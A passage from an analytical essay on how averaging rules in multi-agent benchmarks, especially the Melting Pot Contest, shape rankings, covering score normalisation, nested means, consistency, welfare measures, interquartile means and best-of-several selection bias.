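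LSH played Zaxxon well, scoring more than four times the 820 points of a human beginner. But because its score was scaled by a range of 2 points, this one good result outweighed dozens of weaker ones. Scaled by the range of the five agents' scores instead, LSH's lead over BASS in Zaxxon shrinks to 0.39, which adds less than 0.01 to an average over 55 games.

### The contest's correction

While teams in the Melting Pot Contest were still developing their agents, the organisers found that their leaderboard used the wrong bounds. It had set the random agent's return to 0 and the exploiter's to 1. AIcrowd announced that the rest of the contest, including the final evaluation, would use the Melting Pot 2.0 range, which runs from the worst baseline to the best. The organisers expected the ranking to stay the same because, although scores in some scenarios might fall slightly, they would fall by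 the same factor for every team.

This reasoning holds within one scenario. If the best baseline did better than the exploiter, the new range is wider, and all the gaps between teams in that scenario shrink in proportion. But that scenario also loses influence relative to those whose range stays the same.

In the following example, the random agent scores 10 in scenario 1, the exploiter scores 12 and the best baseline scores 30. The range in scenario 2 is 0 to 100 under both rules.

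| Team | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Mean score, old bounds | Mean score, new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 14 | 40 | (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.20 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30 |
| U | 12 | 70 | (1.0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85 | (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.40 |

T led only because a point in scenario 1 counted fifty times as much as a point in scenario 2. Under the new bounds it counts five times as much, and U leads. A correction like the organisers' always preserves the order of two teams if every range changes by the same factor, or if one team is at least as good as the other in every scenario. Otherwise, whether the order changes depends on how large the leading team's advantage is and which scenarios it comes from.

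At least two of the 22 public scenarios seem to have been affected. One is the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, where the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The old range there must have been close to zero or even negative, and with a negative range a higher return produces a lower score. With a range so close to zero, a scenario that makes up only 2.8% of the total could have decided the ranking. The organisers' expectation is plausible only if the teams' returns there were as close together as those of the random agent and the exploiter, or if the leaderboard treated the scenario differently. The other is the visit to a passive population in Territory, where the random agent was not the worst baseline. Since the correction came before the final evaluation, the old scale could affect the prizes only by having influenced what teams chose to work on.

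Trivedi and colleagues describe the bounds in two ways in their report on the contest. In the account of the evaluation, the bounds are the best and worst baseline scores from the Melting Pot 2.0 paper. In the section on baselines, an exploiter provides the upper bound and a random policy the lower. The two descriptions agree wherever the exploiter scored highest and the random policy lowest. Where they differ, the first is more likely to be right, because it matches AIcrowd's correction and the official scoring rule.

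The ranges used for the 51 held-out scenarios are less certain. The organisers created these scenarios for the contest, so a paper from 2022 cannot contain baseline scores for them. Trivedi and colleagues don't explain whether the organisers ran the baselines again or reused the ranges of similar public scenarios. If they reused ranges, a held-out scenario with much more to collect than its public counterpart would have counted for more than they intended.

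If the organisers did run the baselines again, a total above 1.0 was a demanding standard, because the best baseline can be a different agent in each scenario, and a single baseline averages 1.0 only if it is the best in all of them. The eight teams with totals above 1.0 would then have done better on average than every baseline, and some teams below 1.0 may have too.

AIcrowd's scoring rule set no limit on how far a scenario score could fall below 0 or rise above 1. If all scenarios count equally, a team that scores 6 in one scenario and 0 in five others has the same average as a team that scores 1 in all six. One very bad result can also cancel several good ones. Capping scores at 1 would have stopped one high score from making up for several low ones, but teams would then have got no credit for improving on the best baseline. The contest report gives averages by team and by substrate,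 in which a single extreme scenario score would be hard to detect.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Computer engineers had the same problem when they compared machines by their running times on a set of programs. They usually divided every time by that of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, describes two computers, A and B, that each appear 5.05 times as fast as the other when used as the reference. This happens if B takes ten times as long as A on one program and a tenth as long on another. With A as the reference, A's ratios are both 1, while B's are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. With B as the reference, B's ratios are both 1 and A's average 5.05.

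Fleming and Wallace addressed the problem in 1986. In *How not to lie with statistics*, they argue that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and that one should use the geometric mean, which for n ratios is the nth root of their product. In the example, 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the two computers tie whichever of them is the reference. More generally, if each score is R/b, the geometric means of two agents i and j have the ratio

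G_i / G_j = Π_s (R_is / R_js)^(w_s)

Here the range b cancels, just as the zero point a did for the arithmetic mean. The choice of reference agent therefore no longer affects the ranking and doesn't need to be defended.

However, ratios depend on where zero is set. If agent i gets 20 and agent j gets 10, their ratio is 2, but subtracting a worst-baseline return of 5 from each score first makes it 15/5 = 3. Running times have a natural zero, whereas returns in Melting Pot can be negative. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, a player loses 10 points if others zap it twice in quick succession. A geometric mean of negative scores makes no sense, and a single score of 0 reduces the whole product to 0. The geometric mean also penalises uneven scores, which is a separate reason for using it.

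Even for running times, the geometric mean can hide a large difference in total time. Suppose the first program takes 1 second on A and 10 on B, and the second takes 1,000 seconds on A and 100 on B. The geometric means are equal, but B finishes both programs in 110 seconds and A needs 1,001. Someone who wants to run each program once should add up the times and choose B. Evaluators who combine scores from different substrates have no such total to use.

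## Does a nested average reward consistent performance?

Giving every group the same weight seems to favour all-rounders. An agent that neglects a group loses points however few scenarios the group contains, so it seems that only an agent that does well in every group can win.

The organisers of the Melting Pot Contest expected something like this. Trivedi and colleagues write that a population must do well in both resident and visitor scenarios to get a high score, and that Melting Pot "penalizes overspecialization". Before the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* had described its scenarios as settings where agents must cooperate to get a high per-capita return.

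An agent that neglects one group loses points, but it can still win because it may gain at least as many in the others.

### Why gains can cancel losses

The table shows invented scores for three entrants on the contest's four substrates. Consistency here means small variation across groups unless otherwise stated.

| Entrant | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory | Nested mean |
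|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| K | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| L | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.925 |

L wins despite nearly failing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It scores 0.7 less than H there, which lowers its total by 0.175, but 0.4 more in each of Clean Up and Territory, which raises its total by 0.2. K's scores are less even than H's, but the two tie because K scores 0.3 less in one substrate and 0.1 more in each of the other three.

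Write an agent's average in group g as F + d_g, where F is the nested mean and d_g is the group's deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero, so F does not depend on how large they are. With G groups, an improvement of 0.1 in one group adds 0.1/G to F whether the agent started from 0.2 or from 1.3. A rule that favoured consistency would have to give more credit for the improvement from 0.2.

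The same is true at the lower levels of the average. An agent that scores 0.5 in each of 80 episodes ties with one that scores 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest. A population also doesn't need to do well in both modes. Visitor scenarios have 57% of the weight in the 22 public scenarios, so a population that scores 1.2 in all of them and 0.5 in all resident scenarios gets 0.90, the same as H.

A nested average doesn't reward consistency, because an agent with uneven scores across groups gets the same credit as a consistent agent with the same total. The winner will still usually be good in every group if agents that are strong in one group tend to be strong in the others.

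The average can still lead teams to spread their effort, depending on how scores rise with work. Suppose a team has eight days for four substrates. If the first two days on a substrate raise its score by 0.5 and the next two by only 0.2, the team does best to spend two days on each, for an average of 0.5, rather than four days on each of two substrates, for an average of 0.35. But if the first two days add 0.2 and the next two add 0.5, because an agent needs a lot of groundwork before it scores well, concentrating on two substrates gives the higher average, 0.35 compared with 0.2.

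### Specialisation inside a scenario

Trivedi and colleagues' remark about overspecialisation comes from their discussion of Clean Up. They argue that a reliable population there has members who each spend some time cleaning and some time collecting apples. If all the focal players in a game only harvest, they run out of apples. The game's rules impose this penalty before any averaging, and a good result in Territory can still offset it in the average.

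Tešić and colleagues make a similar distinction in their statistical model of the contest. They assume that strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another within a scenario, so the model multiplies an agent's chances of meeting each of the scenario's demands. Suppose a scenario demands both reciprocity and forgiveness, and ignore the model's other factors. An agent with a 0.9 chance of meeting one demand and a 0.2 chance of meeting the other has an expected score of 0.18, while an agent with a 0.55 chance of meeting each has an expected score of 0.30. If the evaluators instead test the two abilities in separate scenarios and average the results, both agents get 0.55.

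Designers who want agents to have both abilities can therefore build scenarios that require both at once. Even a plain average would then favour the agent that has both. Adding one more scenario for each ability does not have this effect.

### What a high average guarantees

If no score can exceed 1, a very high average does rule out a very poor group. The distances by which the G group averages fall short of 1 add up to G(1 − F). In the worst case, a single group accounts for the whole shortfall, so

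lowest group average ≥ 1 − G(1 − F)

With four groups and a nested mean of 0.95, the groups' shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 add up to 0.2, so no group average can be below 0.80. This minimum falls four times as fast as the mean. At a mean of 0.90, the lowest group average could be 0.60, and at 0.75, an agent could have failed one group completely and scored perfectly in the other three.

For a single scenario, the guarantee is much weaker. One scenario may account for its group's whole shortfall, and since it is only one of n_g scenarios in the group, its own shortfall can be n_g times as large:

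lowest scenario score in group g ≥ 1 − G·n_g(1 − F)

G·n_g is the inverse of the scenario's effective weight, so the less weight a scenario has, the less we can infer about its score from the total. The next table applies the bound to the public scenarios of the Melting Pot Contest, assuming that all scores lie between 0 and 1 (which they did not in the contest).

| Substrate | Scenarios | Guaranteed score in each scenario at a mean of 0.95 | At a mean of 0.98 | Mean needed to guarantee 0.5 |
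|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.958 |
| Territory | 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.969 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | none | 0.52 | 0.979 |
| Clean Up | 9 | none | 0.28 | 0.986 |

An agent could have a nested mean of 0.95 while scoring 0 in the only Clean Up scenario with free riders and 0.2 in a second Clean Up scenario, if it scored perfectly in the other 20. Its Clean Up average would still be 0.80, so even the substrate scores would not look alarming. Nesting penalizes failures most in scenarios that belong to small groups. It penalizes failures in Clean Up less than a flat mean would, because it gives each scenario there less weight.

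Few evaluations produce averages high enough for these bounds to help. In the Concordia Contest, for example, the average was 0.426. An agent with that average could score 0 in a whole group, even if there were only two groups.

Neither bound holds in the Melting Pot Contest, because the organisers set no upper limit on scores. For a team with a mean of 1.1, the formula for groups would put the lowest of the four substrates at 1.4 or higher, which is impossible because the lowest score can't be above the mean. Scores over 1 were common among the 26 submissions that Tešić and colleagues analysed, which averaged about 1.2. If evaluators know the highest possible score U, they can use U − G(U − F) instead. With U = 1.5 and a mean of 1.2, the lowest of four groups could be as low as 0.3.

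Capping all scores at 1 would also change the ranking of the invented entrants. L's two results of 1.3 would count as 1.0 each, lowering its mean to 0.775, while H and K would stay at 0.90. A team that has reached the cap in its best substrates can raise its total only by improving in the others. But below the cap, gains and losses still cancel, so K still ties with H.

### Uneven winners in the Melting Pot Contest

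The contest's final ranking shows that this can happen in practice. Trivedi and colleagues found that the two leading teams did extremely well in a few substrates and severely underperformed in others. They chart the substrate scores and describe some of the differences in the text. Among the eight teams they analysed in more detail, the winner was the worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and team 11, which ranked low overall, was the best in Allelopathic Harvest.

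Their estimates of the teams' abilities in Clean Up, which use a separate scale, range from 1.28 for an entry from team 2 to 2.22 for one from team 4. The team numbers appear to follow the ranking, so the lowest and highest estimates both came from teams near the top.

Two by-products of the statistical analyses give a rough idea of how much each team's scores varied across scenarios. As a benchmark for their prediction models, Trivedi and colleagues predicted each team's score in some scenarios from its average in the rest. The mean squared error of this prediction is roughly the variance of the team's scores, and its square root is a typical distance between a scenario score and the team's average. Tešić and colleagues estimated how closely each submission's scores cluster around their model's predictions, with higher values meaning tighter clustering.

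| Team | Typical distance from the team's own average (scores rescaled to 0–1) | Clustering around the model's predictions, range over the team's submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | 0.22 | 15.2–21.2 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 10.8–20.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 15.3–16.2 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 10.5–12.5 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 27.3–30.4 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 27.0 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 29.7 |

By both measures, teams 1 to 4 were less consistent than teams 5, 6 and 8, which fits the charts. The first measure rests on little data, as each test used only about five scenarios and Trivedi and colleagues repeated it three times. The two measures also come from the same contest results, so they do not confirm each other independently. The pattern is unsurprising with an uncapped average, because a few exceptionally high scores raise both a team's total and its spread.

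Team 11 is missing from the table because its published error, 0.120, is probably a misprint for 0.012. Trivedi and colleagues report an average of 0.042 for the eight errors, which is what 0.012 gives, while 0.120 would give 0.055. If the figure is a misprint, this low-ranked team was the most consistent of the eight, with a typical distance of 0.11. One reason not to rank agents by consistency alone is that an agent can be consistently poor.

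### How the winner played

The winning team, Marlshmallows, trained no agents and instead wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each substrate. In Allelopathic Harvest, its players head for the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, they turn the nearest berry of another colour red. They also zap any green player that comes within range on the way.

In Clean Up, the winner's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall harvest for the rest of the episode. A cleaner switches to harvesting when it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water, and goes back to cleaning when it has seen no apples for 3 steps. Fixed specialists are unreliable because the focal players are drawn at random, so the winner assigned the jobs after the game had started.

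In Territory, the players begin with a set sequence of turns and shots of the wall-claiming beam, so any neighbour that does not do the same must be a background player. The players then claim walls, break into other rooms from step 70 onwards, and attack background players while staying out of their range.

The rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma are simpler. A player collects red tokens if it sees any and green ones otherwise, and once it has at least two of either colour, it interacts with the nearest available player. Another team's description of its own policy suggests that red stands for defection, so the winner's players seem to have defected whenever they could, against each other as well as strangers. The published rules also don't take a partner's past behaviour into account. This plausibly explains their weak result. MeltingTeam, another of the leading teams, found that a focal population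 generally scored higher in these scenarios by always cooperating than by always defecting.

Doing badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have lowered the winner's total only slightly. Trivedi and colleagues estimated low abilities in that substrate and in Allelopathic Harvest for all the submissions they analysed. When every team does poorly in a substrate, it barely separates them, even if it has a quarter of the nominal weight. For instance, if the winner scored 0.4 less than a rival in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would lose 0.1 in the total, which it could make up by scoring 0.2 more than the rival in both Clean Up and Territory.

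The team rookie, listed second in the contest report and probably the runner-up, describes its own result in Allelopathic Harvest as quite poor. It had trained neural networks and added some prepared strategies. In Allelopathic Harvest, its players were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, once all the berries were one colour, so that they could recognise one another and avoid zapping their own side. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue, and noticed only on the last day. The mistake affected one of four substrates, and high scores elsewhere evidently made up for much of it.

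Trivedi and colleagues think that the leading teams probably overfitted their training to certain substrates. That explanation does not fit these two cases well, since one team had no training to overfit and the other made a coding error. Each substrate also had its own population, so training one for Clean Up could make another worse at the Prisoner's Dilemma only by using up the team's time.

In the contest, consistent scores across substrates would therefore have shown that a team had built four good populations, not that any one agent could cope with four environments. Each member of MeltingTeam took charge of one substrate, so differences between the team's four scores partly reflect the work of different people. Consistency across co-players on the same substrate is a property of the agents, but the average does not reward it either.

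### Two checks that test something else

Trivedi and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on a few extreme results. They used the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The order of the teams stayed the same, although their scores were much closer together. They also found little overlap between the 95% confidence intervals for the original scores.

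These checks make it unlikely that the order was due to lucky episodes. They do not test whether the leading teams were consistent across substrates, because a population that fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma in every episode has a reliably low score there. The interquartile mean may hide such a failure, depending on how it is applied. Suppose a team scores 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2 in four substrates, with the same scores in every episode. Trimming the episodes separately in each substrate leaves its average at 1.0. Pooling all the episodes before trimming removes the best and worst substrates and raises the average to 1.1. The gaps between the teams are much smaller under the interquartile mean, which suggests that part of the leaders' margin came from their highest-scoring episodes.

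### Were the hidden scenarios too familiar?

The organisers' second explanation for the uneven winners was that the hidden scenarios were more like the public ones than they had expected. That is plausible, since they had built both sets from the same classes. AIcrowd also told entrants that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test, and those 12 scenarios made up nearly a quarter of that test.

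Such similarity helps hand-tuned policies. Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of the winner's success to its developers repeatedly watching how their rules performed in various scenarios and adjusting them. These rules might have failed with more unusual co-players. For example, a bot that copied the opening sequence in Territory would have passed as a team-mate.

The similarity of the scenarios can explain why the leading teams kept their high scores in the final, but not why they kept their places despite low scores elsewhere. If anything, similar scenarios should have made it easier for teams to notice and fix poor performance on a substrate during development. More varied scenarios might have lowered the winner's best scores and put a different team first, but that team could have been just as uneven, because high scores would still have offset low ones in the average.

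Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries tended to do especially well in scenarios without prosocial demands, and that some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity or at following conventions. High scores in scenarios where cooperation helped little could thus make up for lower scores where it mattered. New scenarios would reduce this effect only if they changed how often the test requires cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a different scoring rule, ranking teams by their scores in each substrate, would have prevented a win based on only a few substrates.

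### When the average is the right quantity

An agent with uneven performance can still be the right winner. The contest defines cooperative intelligence as an expected return over a distribution of scenarios, and a user may want to maximize that. If each kind of situation occurs in use in proportion to its weight in the evaluation, and gains in one can offset losses in another, the agent with the highest average will have the highest total return over the long run.

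Suppose a firm uses an agent for 1,000 small negotiations a year, spread evenly over four kinds of partner. One agent earns €50 from every negotiation. Another earns €90, €80 and €60 per negotiation with three kinds of partner and loses €10 with the fourth, for an average of €55. The uneven agent brings in about €55,000 a year and the steady one €50,000, so a firm that followed a rule ranking the steady agent first would earn about €5,000 less a year.

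The firm needs many negotiations to benefit reliably from the uneven agent's higher average. Over 1,000 negotiations with partners who arrive at random, the uneven agent is almost certain to earn more than the steady agent. Over ten, it has about a one-in-three chance of earning less. The partners also have to vary. If the firm's branch in one town deals only with the fourth kind of partner, that branch loses money on every deal, and the higher average helps it only if other branches share their gains.

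Some losses cannot be offset. A player eliminated in Territory stays out for the rest of the episode, and outside a game, a failure may ruin the user or harm someone who receives none of the gains. Anyone who weighs a loss more heavily than an equally large gain elsewhere needs a rule that penalises spread in scores.

The defence is harder to apply to the Melting Pot Contest. The organisers weighted the substrates equally, but they did not claim the four situations are equally common anywhere. Scores are also relative to each scenario's baselines. An extra 0.1 in Clean Up adds as much to the total as an extra 0.1 in Territory, but nothing shows that a user would value them equally. If one accepts the organisers' weights and scales, the winner had the highest average, and its weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no reason to deny it the prize.

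The expected return is also a reason to choose the entrant with the highest average only if the user must use one entrant everywhere. In the contest, a user could have combined populations from different teams. With the invented entrants above, the user could take K's population for Allelopathic Harvest, H's for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and L's for Clean Up and Territory. This combination averages 1.125, compared with 0.925 for L, the best single entrant.

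## What do the averages inside a single scenario conceal?

Evaluators compute each scenario score by averaging first over the focal players in each episode and then over episodes. As a last step in the Melting Pot Contest, the organisers kept only each team's best submission.

### Who among the focal players gets the reward

Four focal players have a per-capita return of 10 whether each gets 10 points or one gets 40 and the others get nothing. Whether the split matters depends on whom the agents work for. A firm that runs all four and pools their earnings may not mind. But if each agent bargains for a different person, the unequal split leaves three of the four people with nothing.

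Some contest strategies divided the rewards unequally by design. The team monkey_king, one of the top six, assigned jobs in Clean Up after its players lined up along the river. With four or more focal players, one stayed in the water to clean, one switched between cleaning and eating, and the rest ate. The permanent cleaner presumably collected no apples, but its team-mates' harvest made up for this in the average.

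Inequality among players changes their average score only if it also changes their total. While training for the Prisoner's Dilemma, MeltingTeam found that some of its players picked up all the tokens, leaving others with none and unable to interact with anyone. The team added a penalty for taking more than one token, and its results improved.

A separate measure can show how evenly players share the rewards. Leibo and colleagues use one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

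Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ)

Here m is the number of players and rᵢ is the return of player i, with negative returns counted as 0. Four returns of 10 give Q = 1, while returns of 40, 0, 0 and 0 give Q = 0.25. Leibo and colleagues describe the measure as 0 when only one player gets anything, but this formula gives 1/m in that case. They applied the measure to background players, but it works equally well for focal ones.

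*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports total reward and equality separately for this reason. It also measures how much work the agents do for the public good and how evenly they share it. The evenness score is 0 if a single agent does all the work and 1 if all do the same amount, so it would reveal a team that relies on one agent to do all the cleaning.

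### What happens to the background players

The score excludes the rewards of background players. In the Clean Up episode described earlier, four focal players collected 80 apples and three free riders collected 90. If the focal players instead zapped the free riders whenever they entered the orchard, the totals might change to 120 and 10. The focal per-capita return would then rise from 20 to 30, although the combined total would fall from 170 apples to 130.

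Harm to a background player can lower the score only if it affects the focal players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, several public scenarios have co-players that retaliate after one or more defections, so exploiting them lowers the score. In Territory, an eliminated player cannot retaliate.

Trivedi and colleagues examined the top 12 submissions after the contest and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. In one Territory episode they illustrate, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the land.

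Low background returns do not always indicate bad behaviour. Some bots in Territory are aggressors, and a population that defends itself well will lower their returns. It would help to know what the same bots earn alongside the baseline agents. But under the winner's published rules for Territory, its players attack any background player they can reach, even if it has done nothing hostile. One of the public scenarios has a visitor that does nothing, so attacking it would not be self-defence.

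The teams' descriptions show that they understood what the score rewards. MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal players and defect against background players. It could not find a reliable way to tell them apart, so it trained its players to cooperate with everyone. The team rookie wanted much the same strategy. In Territory, it thought players should be "extremely aggressive" because their victims could not come back, and, like the winner, it used an opening routine to identify its own side.

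Trivedi and colleagues describe focal agents in Clean Up that formed a line to recognise one another and then started cleaning, which prompted reciprocating bots to clean too. The focal agents then switched permanently to eating. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, but it left the cleaning to the bots.

The problem was worst with hand-written rules. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not accounted for teams writing rules to do so.

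Earlier experiments had shown that the two kinds of return can favour different agents. Leibo and colleagues trained each of three learning algorithms in two versions, a selfish one rewarded for its own return and a "prosocial" one rewarded for the whole group's. Overall, the prosocial versions had lower focal scores. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, for example, selfish agents trained with the A3C algorithm got 30.9 points each, while prosocial ones got 5.7. But background players did better on average with the prosocial agents, so ranking by focal return alone tends to put the better partners lower.

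The mean background return also hides inequality among the background bots. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, prosocial agents greatly raised the mean but made the bots' returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest this happened because only some of the bots found a prosocial player to exploit.

### Three ways to measure welfare

The organisers concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. Their report mentions three:

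- Utilitarian welfare is the sum of all players' returns.
- Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player.
- Nash welfare is the product of all players' returns, which favours an even division when the total is the same.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) illustrates the Nash measure with two players who have 8 points between them. An equal split gives 4 × 4 = 16, while a split of 2 and 6 gives 2 × 6 = 12.

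The table applies these measures to invented returns for a small version of Territory, with two focal players and one background player.

| Outcome | Focal returns | Background return | Focal mean | Utilitarian | Rawlsian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share the land | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Focal players kill the third | 15, 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Focal players give way | 4, 4 | 25 | 4 | 33 | 4 | 400 |

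The focal mean is highest when the focal players kill the third player. Utilitarian welfare is the same for killing as for sharing, because the survivors take over all the victim's land, and it is highest when the focal players let the third player take most of the land. Sharing scores highest only on the Rawlsian and Nash measures. For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues used the utilitarian measure to define cooperation, but adding that measure to the ranking might not have discouraged the killing in Territory.

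In other games, the choice of measure makes little difference. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 scenarios in which two players each choose between two actions. The three measures give the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios and differ only in Chicken, in about two fifths of cases. In Chicken, the utilitarian total is often as high when one player concedes as when both cooperate, but the Rawlsian and Nash measures are higher when both cooperate. Because the measures mostly agreed, the paper reports only the utilitarian one in its main results.

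That agreement may not extend to Melting Pot. All the games in GT-HarmBench are symmetric and have only two players, whereas in Territory a group can take everything from one player without reducing the total. Cobben and colleagues also compare only which outcome is best, but a contest has to rank agents that fall short of the best outcome in different ways.

The Nash measure needs an adjustment when returns can be negative, because two players who each lose 5 points have a product of 25, the same as two who each gain 5. Cobben and colleagues avoid this by measuring each player's return from its lowest possible payoff in the game.

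All three measures also assume that one player's points can be compared with another's. A bot's points may not represent anyone's welfare, since designers often train bots on rewards other than the game's. Smith and colleagues avoid such comparisons in their formal account of the Concordia Contest by scoring the share of agents, including background agents, who cooperate. The designers must therefore decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative.

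### Steady agents and erratic ones

An agent that scores 0.5 in every episode has the same mean as one that alternates between 0 and 1. Someone who will use the agent only once, or who cannot tolerate a single failure, would want to know which kind it is. Some benchmarks therefore require agents to succeed in repeated trials.

Scores may vary between episodes for a reason that the evaluators could have reported. In one public scenario in Allelopathic Harvest, the visitors plant either red or green berries. If a population scores 0.9 with red planters and 0.1 with green ones, and meets them equally often, its scenario score is 0.5. From that average alone, the population looks mediocre with both kinds of visitor.

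Tešić and colleagues kept more of this information by averaging the contest's scores over blocks of five episodes instead of all 80, but even blocks of five remove much of the variation. If an agent scores 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, the standard deviation is 0.5 for its episode scores but only 0.22 for its block averages. They justified the blocks by showing that scores did not rise or fall systematically from the first episode to the last. An erratic agent would also pass that test, because its scores vary without any trend.

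A graph of the full distribution would show the difference between the two agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold. For the steady agent, the share is 100% up to a threshold of 0.5 and then drops to zero. For the alternating agent, it is 50% from 0 to 1. When no scores are negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. Both areas are 0.5, so the two agents have the same mean.

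### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which the contest's organisers used to check their ranking. With 80 episodes, it leaves out the 20 worst and the 20 best, so a few extreme results have little influence. They have little influence on the median too, but the median would not change if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half of its tasks, whereas the interquartile mean would fall sharply.

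The interquartile mean does not reward reliability, however. The alternating agent still gets 0.5, because 20 zeros and 20 ones remain after trimming. For an agent that scores 1 in a share p of its episodes and 0 in the others, the result is

- 0 if p is at most 25%,
- 2p − 0.5 if p is between 25% and 75%,
- 1 if p is at least 75%.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so an agent that scores 1.0 in three episodes out of four and 0 in the rest gets a perfect 1.0. An agent that scores 0.75 in every episode has the same ordinary mean but an interquartile mean of only 0.75, so it ranks below the unreliable agent.

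The contest's ranking held when Trivedi and colleagues applied the interquartile mean over episodes. As explained earlier, trimming each substrate's episodes separately cannot reveal uneven performance across substrates, and pooling them first may remove the failures. The 51 scenarios with 80 episodes each give 4,080 results, and the interquartile mean discards the lowest 1,020 and the highest 1,020. Each of these quarters is equivalent to almost 13 scenarios. A team could fail in every episode of 12 scenarios without any of those results entering its score, whether it got 0.2 or −2 in them. Trimming the pooled results would also remove many of the very high results that let the leading teams make up for their weak substrates, but it would not show which substrates were weak.

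*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games. It averages scores over the variants of each game, so that games with more variants do not count for more, then takes the interquartile mean across games. If an agent copes with most of the modifications but breaks down in a few games, the interquartile mean may discard the scores from those games.

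The contest's check also differs from the original method in what it repeats. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, each run trains the agent from scratch. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that results based on only a few runs, as most papers report, could misrepresent which algorithm was better. Each contest episode instead tests the same finished population again, so the check accounts for luck during play but not during training. This hardly matters for the winner, whose rules involved no training, but a team that used reinforcement learning might have obtained a better or worse population by training again with the same method.

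### The best of three submissions

The last step took a maximum instead of an average. Each team could select up to three submissions, and only the best one counted. AIcrowd announced that if a team did not choose, the organisers would use its top three by validation score.

Taking the highest of several scores tends to select an overestimate. Suppose a team enters three equally good submissions whose measured scores differ only by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be 0.85 standard errors too high on average. The expected excess is 0.56 standard errors with two submissions and zero with one.

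In the final, chance differences between episodes probably added little. If a submission's scores within a scenario have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over all 4,080 episodes has a standard error of about 0.008, and the expected bonus for three submissions is less than 0.01. (Tešić and colleagues report that eight weaker submissions had only 20 episodes per scenario, which would double the standard error for those.)

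Real differences between a team's submissions can matter more. If one team's entries score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and another's all score 1.05, the first team wins by 1.1 to 1.05, although its average is lower. A team that submits three different strategies also has three chances to suit the co-players in the hidden scenarios. The winner, for instance, submitted one version of its Allelopathic Harvest policy that preferred red berries and one that preferred green. Someone who had to choose a version before meeting the co-players would not have this advantage.

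The rule was at least the same for every team, but Agarwal and colleagues describe a case in which it was not. An algorithm called CURL had appeared better than an older one, DER, but CURL's scores came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL had, and their own results strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm.

An organiser who lets teams enter several submissions can avoid the bias by choosing the best submission on one set of episodes and scoring it on a fresh set. This removes the bonus for lucky episodes, but the fresh set would also need new scenarios to remove the bonus for happening to suit the chosen co-players.

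## Which scoring rules do reward consistency, and what do they cost?

A scoring rule rewards consistency across groups if an agent gains more by improving where it is weak than by improving the same amount where it is strong. The arithmetic mean gives the same credit for both. The table shows how the mean and eight alternatives score the three agents from the earlier example. P scores 0.60 in both groups, Q scores 0.80 in X and 0.10 in Y, and R scores 0.35 in X and 0.95 in Y.

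| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested mean | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | R |
| Power mean with exponent 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.61 | R |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.58 | P |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.51 | P |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | P |
| Average of the worst quarter of scenarios | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | P |
| Mean minus twice the standard deviation | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.05 | P |
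| Floor of 0.30 in each group, then the mean | 0.60 | fails | 0.65 | R |
| Success in all of three trials | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.45 | R |

The last row treats each score as the agent's chance of success in one episode. P, the steady agent, wins under five of the rules. R still wins under the mildest power mean and under a low floor, because the penalties those rules impose are too small to outweigh its higher average.

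### Power means

The power mean of the group averages m₁ to m_G is

M_p = ((1/G) Σ_g m_g^p)^(1/p)

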